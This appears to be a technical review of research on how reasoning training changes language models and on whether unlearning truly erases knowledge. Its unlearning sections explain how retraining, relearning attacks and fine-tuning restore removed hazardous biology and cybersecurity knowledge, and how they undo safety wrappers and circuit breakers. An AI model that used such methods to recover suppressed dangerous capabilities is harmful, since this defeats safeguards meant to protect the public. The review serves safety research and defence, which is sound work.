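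The two main kinds of reasoning training differ in where the solutions the model trains on come from. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more likely. In distillation, the model learns to imitate solutions from a stronger thinking model, so it can learn steps it would never have written itself.

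### Wrappers and strengthened circuits

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely changes the capabilities a model gained in pretraining. Usually the model learns a small transformation on top of them, called a wrapper, which can make a capability seem to have disappeared. When they fine-tuned the model again on a task for which the hidden capability was useful, it started using the capability after only a few training steps. Learning it from scratch would presumably take longer, so the weights had probably kept it. Jain and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning a model further.

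Reasoning training is meant to improve a skill rather than hide one, so *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) is a closer comparison. It studied entity tracking, which a model needs, for example, to say which box holds the apple after reading what each box contains. Models fine-tuned on mathematics were much better at this than the original model, but they all used mostly the same circuit as the original, which tracks the position of the right entity. The original model's circuit, run with the fine-tuned weights, outperformed the whole original model. Most of the improvement came from better handling of the position information. But the original model could already track entities to some extent, so this case can't show what happens when a base model lacks the skill being trained.

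### Finding reasoning behaviours

To test whether a model has reasoning skills before reasoning training, researchers need to identify the separate skills involved. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) did this by hand, comparing 100 reasoning chains from the thinking model DeepSeek-R1 with 100 answers from GPT-4o. It then chose behaviours such as restating the task and testing an example as targets for steering. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites later work suggesting that base models already contain directions for backtracking.

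Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used a sparse autoencoder to identify the behaviours. They averaged a thinking model's internal states over each sentence of its reasoning and trained the autoencoder on about 430,000 of these averages. The autoencoders they selected had only 5 to 15 features, at most three of which could be active for one sentence, so each feature had to represent a broad kind of sentence. Another language model then gave the features names based on examples, such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Answer Declarations". For one model, a person labelled the 15 features without seeing these names, and the two sets of labels matched fully for eight features and partly for six.

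### Steering a base model with a thinking model's timing

A feature that describes a sentence need not cause the model to write it. Venhoff and colleagues therefore trained a steering vector for each behaviour and used the vectors to build a hybrid of the two models:

1. Run the base model on text that the thinking model wrote, and find the positions where the base model's top prediction differs from the actual next token.
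2. Label each of these positions with the behaviour whose feature is most active in the thinking model.
3. Train one vector per behaviour, along with a small network that sets the vector's strength, to make the base model predict the thinking model's token. The base model's weights stay fixed.
4. On a new question, run both models side by side. If their top predictions agree, use that token. If they differ, select a behaviour from the thinking model's state, add its vector to the base model's state, and let the base model write the token.

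The hybrid turns these vectors on and off as the answer develops, whereas a function vector selects a task for the whole answer. Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the score gap between the base and thinking models the hybrid recovered. On GSM8K, for example, the base model Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.5%, its thinking version 93.4% and the hybrid 90.7%, so it recovered 19.2 of 21.9 points, or 88%.

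The experiment covered nine pairs. The Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models had only RL, the R1-Distill models learned from DeepSeek-R1's text, and QwQ-32B had both kinds of training. Each cell gives the share of the gap recovered, followed by the share of tokens steered in brackets:

| Base model | Thinking model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | 83% (7%) | 95% (6%) | 107% (5%) |
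| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | 71% (9%) | 83% (5%) | 88% (5%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | 88% (7%) | 50% (6%) | 49% (6%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | 94% (12%) | 60% (12%) | 49% (12%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | −3% (16%) | 6% (12%) | −9% (12%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill-8B | −3% (18%) | 1% (13%) | −6% (13%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B | 22% (15%) | 18% (13%) | 15% (14%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | 32% (23%) | 15% (23%) | 13% (24%) |
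| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 29% (29%) | 14% (23%) | 16% (22%) |

The RL pairs recovered 76% on average. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the distilled pairs, but the four results in the table average about 8%, and the average reaches 11% only if QwQ-32B is included. They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning behaviours it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

The 32-billion-parameter pairs are the best evidence for this difference. ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-32B started from the same base model and improved on MATH500 by similar amounts (35 and 37 points), but the hybrid recovered 60% of the gap in one case and 15% in the other.

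### How much the thinking model contributes

In the hybrid, the thinking model runs beside the base model for the whole answer and determines when to steer it and towards which behaviour, so the base model is not reasoning on its own. In tests on ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, but steering at random positions gave −8% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. Choosing behaviours at random gave 20% to 28%.

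The thinking model may also contribute more than timing, because the vectors were trained to reproduce its tokens. There are too few vectors to contain the answers to the test problems, but they could contain some of what reasoning training added. Differences in prompting may also explain part of the gap. The thinking models were told to reason step by step and mark their final answer, while the base and hybrid models received only the question. In the ORZ-0.5B pair, about 30% of the steering was towards "Answer Declarations", which may have partly made up for the missing instructions.

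The results for R1-Distill-14B are harder to interpret. Its vectors raised the base model's score from 77.3% to 81.7% on GSM8K and from 63.4% to 69.5% on MATH500. But on MATH500, 82% of the steering was towards "Problem Restatement" and 17% towards "Metacognitive Markers", with less than 1% towards numeric computation. On GSM8K, 65% was towards restatement and 35% towards metacognitive markers. Restating a problem doesn't solve it, but it may help the base model use the question more carefully, or lead it into a style of text in which careful working is more common. The experiment doesn't show which, and it doesn't identify a mathematical skill that the base model had failed to use.

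About four-fifths of the gap for this pair also remains unexplained. The distilled model may have learned new ways to reason, as Venhoff and colleagues suggest, but they acknowledge that their vectors may have failed to elicit what the base model could do. Differences in wording could also contribute, since the vectors have to reproduce the style of another model's text as well as its reasoning. Timing doesn't explain the whole gap in the RL pairs either, since between 40% and 51% of it remained for ORZ-7B and ORZ-32B on the two sets of MATH problems.

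### Knowing where and knowing what

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a related experiment that separates where an intervention occurs from what it contains. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained with RL, on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models differed on the most likely next token, the researchers inserted the RL model's token rather than adding vectors.

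| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same start, then the base model's own top token wherever the models differ | 14.7% |
| RL model's top token wherever the models differ | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |

Only about 4% of the tokens came from the RL model, but they recovered 90.5% of its gain. A single opening word recovered about a third. The method in the third row used the RL model to find the positions but not to choose the words, and it gained much less than the full method, so the RL model's choice of words also mattered.

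Fixed rules for reflection did worse than no intervention. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at set points lowered accuracy to 4.5%, although the RL model uses the word often. Zhang and colleagues also examined problems that the base model failed in all 16 attempts but the combined method sometimes solved. In the successful answers, about three-quarters of the replacements changed ordinary content words, often just the phrasing. To test the timing account more directly, they suggest keeping only the reflective words at the positions the RL model chooses and comparing the result with a rule that inserts them equally often.

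### Many attempts at one problem

If RL only makes existing solutions more likely, a base model should be able to find the same solutions when it has enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems, and RL changes these chances to 80% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 40%. But pass@256, which allows 256 attempts at each problem, falls from 99% to 50%.

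In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL models did better with one or a few attempts per problem, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the RL models could. A distilled model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts tested, which fits the difference that Venhoff and colleagues found by steering.

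*The Invisible Leash* (2025) also concludes that current RL mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the RL model lost its lead at 256 attempts, solving 61.4% of the problems while the base model solved 61.6%. With the RL model's tokens inserted, the base model solved 67.5%, significantly more than the RL model but not clearly more than the base model alone. An RL model's own pass@k can therefore understate how useful its token choices are.

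### What pass@k can miss

A model may reach a correct answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would find the right one at least once 23% of the time in 256 attempts and 64% of the time in 1,024. Base models may benefit more from guessing because their answers vary more. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the RL model.

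Yue and colleagues knew of this problem and read the reasoning behind some rare successes. On GSM8K questions that the base model got right less than 5% of the time, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. On AIME, they found one for five of six questions, a very small sample. Their programming results are more convincing because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

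*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which requires both the reasoning and the answer to be correct. The study reports that RL improved reasoning by this measure at every number of attempts. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether a correct answer should count when the reasoning behind it is wrong.

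Pass@k also can't show that a model is unable to solve a problem, since it might solve in the next 256 attempts what it failed to solve in the first 256. A high pass@k doesn't mean that a base model is nearly as useful as its RL version, because someone still has to identify the correct attempt.

### Whether longer training reaches new problems

Some researchers think the base models' lead reflects how RL has been used so far. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to a checkpoint from partway through pretraining and raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning the same checkpoint before RL only made its existing solutions more reliable. However, 32 attempts is a weaker test than the hundreds Yue and colleagues used.

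The strongest claim comes from ProRL, a 2025 study reporting that prolonged RL lets models solve problems their base models can't. According to *The Invisible Leash*, defenders of this claim argue that base models match RL-trained ones only in areas that pretraining covered thoroughly, and that RL can expand reasoning substantially elsewhere.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 RL models, including a later version of ProRL, with the models they started from. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more reliably after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. Yang calls the third part reach and subtracts the reverse cases from it to allow for luck. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four physics and mathematics sets.

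This result depends on which problems count as unsolved. If they also included those on which the starting model sometimes ran out of tokens, the later ProRL model's reach would be 6.7 points. All 20 models started from models that already reasoned at length, so the study provides little evidence about what the first round of reasoning training adds.

Yang also compared solutions to problems that the starting model solved only occasionally. Language model judges identified 26 steps that made the RL model's solution succeed, and found all of them in the starting model's other attempts. In 17 cases, the starting model had written the step even in a wrong solution but had not carried it through. RL seems to have made these models more reliable at applying what they can already retrieve.

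RL can improve retrieval too. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that RL makes models better at recalling facts directly, and that the improvement carries over from one set of questions to another. Since the training questions don't supply most of the facts tested, the weights probably held those facts before RL.

### Learning to combine skills

Standard RL works poorly on problems that a model always fails. Common methods compare each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a success rate of 0.1%, a group of eight attempts contains a correct one only 0.8% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as a reason standard RL doesn't get past the base model's limits, and argues that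 training on a suitable sequence of problems can get past them. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found in a controlled setting that a model learned a new action once enough groups had included an attempt that succeeded using it.

But a model can also succeed for the first time by combining steps it already knows. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL builds new lines of reasoning this way, by making the model more reliable at each step it can already solve. In an invented example, if a solution needs ten independent steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about 35% of the time. Whether this counts as a new skill depends partly on how the term is defined.

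*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and others that more cleanly separates individual skills from their combination. They first taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). RL then taught the models to combine the functions, and the ability carried over to new settings. Although the models already knew f and g, it is hard to describe this as only learning when to use an old skill.

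Qu therefore proposes measuring, before RL begins, whether the model can perform each step separately and whether it ever produces a complete solution. If it does both, RL mostly makes existing solutions more reliable. If it can only perform the steps, RL may teach it to combine them, but only if some attempts succeed. In tests on made-up tasks with three small models, some versions could perform every step reliably but did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of training on worked combinations produced some successes, and RL then led to large gains.

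## Knowledge that remains after unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model, such as private data or dangerous biology, while keeping the rest. Developers use it because retraining a large model without the unwanted text would cost far more.

Most methods need a forget set, which contains the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set, which contains knowledge to keep. One simple method, gradient difference, minimises

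−(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set),

so the model gets worse at predicting the first set but stays good at predicting the second. Another common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disrupts the model's internal states when it reads unwanted text and preserves them on other text.

### Erased storage or blocked retrieval

If a model stops answering questions about a fact after unlearning, unlearning may have erased the fact from the weights or only blocked its retrieval. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, describes a family of methods that leave the weights unchanged and intervene only while the model runs, so they don't erase the fact. Methods that do change the weights may not erase much either, since fine-tuning often adds only a wrapper over existing capabilities.

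Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of erasure. Suppose a model has to unlearn that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has erased the year, the final weights should be no different, apart from random variation in training, from what they would have been if the right answer were 1949. In the terms of information theory, the weights and the answer then share no information:

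I(weights after unlearning; answer) = 0

### Retraining on some of the removed facts

Measuring how much knowledge remains in a model's weights after unlearning is impractical to do directly, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a retraining test. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, divided the facts at random into five parts of 157 questions each, fine-tuned the model on four parts, and tested it on the fifth. If retraining on the four parts brings back facts in the fifth, the weights must still have held those facts.

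This conclusion holds only if the facts are independent. If the retraining questions include the year a war ended, the model could work out roughly when the peace treaty was signed, even if unlearning had erased that date. Deeb and Roger therefore used facts that reveal little about each other, such as the dates of separate events in the 20th century. As a check, they retrained a model on random birthdays that it had never learned. Its accuracy on other birthdays reached at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

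They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly in Llama 3 8B, and calculated

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

For facts from pretraining, Deeb and Roger found recovery rates of at least 88% with every method when unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. This rate doesn't subtract lucky guesses, so it somewhat overstates recovery. If the original model scored 70%, for example, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 36%, which is still far below 88%. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, retraining restored most of the event dates.

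They also tried the test on facts they knew the model still held. They taught the model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. Unlearning therefore could not change the weights that stored the birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

The result was different for invented birthdays when fine-tuning and unlearning could both change the whole model. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, so accuracy was too. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which unlearning can easily reverse. Benchmarks that teach a model made-up facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

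Unlearning may not have erased facts even if retraining fails to bring them back. Retraining can remove a block that many facts share, but it may not help if each fact is hidden in a different place. Stored facts can fail a similar test even without unlearning, as those from the invented biographies did when the training data contained only one wording of each. The test is also hard to apply to skills, because a skill such as programming doesn't divide easily into independent pieces.

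### A planted secret

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, studied a transformer small enough to control completely, with four layers and 810,496 parameters. They trained it until it completed a secret sentence with a probability of 1.000. Causal tracing pointed to one attention head, and an edit to that head lowered the probability to 0.00013. They then trained edited models on the secret itself and counted the steps until its probability exceeded 0.9:

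| Where they edited the model | Steps until the secret returned |
|---|---|
| Value matrix (attention) | 1 |
| Embedding | 2 |
| MLP | 3 |
| Value matrix and MLP | 3 |
| No edit | 2 |

None of the edits made the secret hard to restore. The differences between the edits mean little because even the unedited model took two steps. The comparison also lacks a model that had never seen the secret, and such a model might learn one short sentence almost as quickly. Training on other text did not restore the secret, whose probability stayed below 0.0026 for all 50 steps.

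After the edit, a linear probe could still distinguish the secret's opening words from ordinary text with perfect accuracy. But Rupa and Andy acknowledge that a probe is almost certain to succeed when the model holds only one secret, because the probe can do so just by detecting those words.

They therefore trained a second model on nine secrets and tested each probe on a secret it had not been trained on. They also tried an unusually thorough form of unlearning, training the model to imitate another that had never memorised anything. The probability of the secrets fell to about 0.00003, yet the probe was still 92.2% accurate, compared with at most 66.1% on the imitated model. This is better evidence that unlearning leaves traces. However, the probe detects whether the model once memorised how a text continues. It does not recover the continuation, so it can't show that the weights still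 hold the secret itself.

### Changes that retraining reverses

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why unlearned facts return so easily. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a model's states vary most. In the MLP outputs of Llama 3.1 8B, a few dominant components accounted for most of the variation. For each component, they measured how much of the change from unlearning was undone by retraining:

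recovery = (state after unlearning − state after retraining) / (state after unlearning − original state)

Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Changes to the minor components lasted longer. A simplified theory predicts this pattern:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c × variance × retraining steps),

where c is a constant. Suppose c × variance is 1 for a dominant component and 0.01 for a minor one (invented numbers). After three steps, retraining has reversed 95% of the change in the first but only 3% of the change in the second.

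Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the states before computing the unlearning loss. They combined it with MLP Breaking, which pushes MLP outputs away from their original directions, and with an earlier technique called CIR, which removes dominant components from the weight updates. They then applied Deeb and Roger's test. These are the accuracies after retraining on the other facts:

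| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Event dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

MCU alone helped only slightly here, and CIR accounts for most of the improvement. But CIR also avoids the dominant components, so its success fits the same explanation. When Xiao and colleagues removed 32 random directions instead of the 32 dominant ones, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after retraining was 37.6% instead of 31.6%.

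The best results are close to guessing, but the knowledge may not have been erased. Xiao and colleagues describe the minor components as holding information specific to single examples. If unlearning blocks each fact along its own direction, retraining on some facts will do little to unblock the others, even if the weights still hold them all. Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail in a similar case.

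### Filtering the training data

Developers can avoid having to erase knowledge by keeping it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents related to hazardous biology. Their strong filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing post-training safeguards.

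Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the model's states on unwanted text, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. Such training can unblock knowledge still in the weights, but it can't teach specialised facts missing from the text.

Models trained on filtered data can still use the missing facts when the prompt supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models performed well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

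A document about something else may contain a few unwanted sentences, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They measured the effect by comparing how much computation filtered and unfiltered models needed to predict medical text equally well. At their largest model size, 1.8 billion parameters, the unfiltered model needed about 1/30 as much computation as a model trained with document filtering, and less than 1/7,000 as much as one trained with token filtering.

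Filtering also held up better than unlearning when someone retrained the model on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford report that filtering was ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method, and O'Brien and colleagues found that it had a similar advantage over post-training safeguards.

### Routing a subject into removable weights

Gradient routing lets the model train on the unwanted text but directs what it learns into weights that developers can later delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Training then treated three kinds of text differently:

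- Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights.
- A tenth of the other articles ran with the reserved weights set to zero, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles, which could include some unlabelled biology, updated all the weights.

After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero. They had trained the model to concentrate the knowledge in those weights, whereas deleting a component found in an ordinary model may leave the knowledge stored elsewhere.

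Gradient routing has an advantage over filtering when labels are wrong. A filtered model learns from every unwanted document that the filter misses. With gradient routing, the weights reserved for the unwanted subject already specialise in it, so they tend to absorb unlabelled examples too. In a smaller test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

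They then retrained the Wikipedia models on a mixture of biology and other articles until each predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything:

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter that removes biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter that also removes medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
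| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM withstood retraining about as well as filtering. It also made training on general knowledge about 5% less efficient, and this general damage may explain some of its resistance. When Shilov and colleagues compared the SGTM model with a filtered model trained for less time, so that both were equally good at other subjects, the two models' results converged late in retraining. All these models are tiny by current standards, and the study measured how well they predicted text, not whether they could answer questions.

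### What fast relearning proves

A model may relearn a subject quickly because it has learned related subjects. For example, a model trained on medicine and chemistry texts has already learned much of the vocabulary of biology. Fast relearning is therefore evidence of leftover knowledge only if the model relearns the subject faster than a comparable model learns it for the first time.

The Wikipedia experiment includes such a comparison. The RMU model and the model trained without biology articles were both trained on articles about medicine and chemistry, but the RMU model needed 50 retraining steps and the other needed 325. Related knowledge from other articles can't explain that difference, so RMU must have left behind something that the model had learned from biology articles. It could be the facts themselves, or only general concepts that make the facts easier to relearn. The experiment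 can't distinguish these because the model also learns biology from the retraining text, but Deeb and Roger's test can, as long as the facts are independent.

Slow relearning doesn't prove erasure either. *DETER* (2026) reports that actively suppressing a subject during pretraining makes it harder to learn later than filtering alone does. Filtering already keeps out most of the subject, so suppression probably adds much of this difficulty by making the model slower to learn, rather than by leaving less knowledge in its weights. Resistance can also depend on how hard someone tries to overcome it. Deeb and Roger tested a model that other researchers had trained to resist harmful fine-tuning. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.
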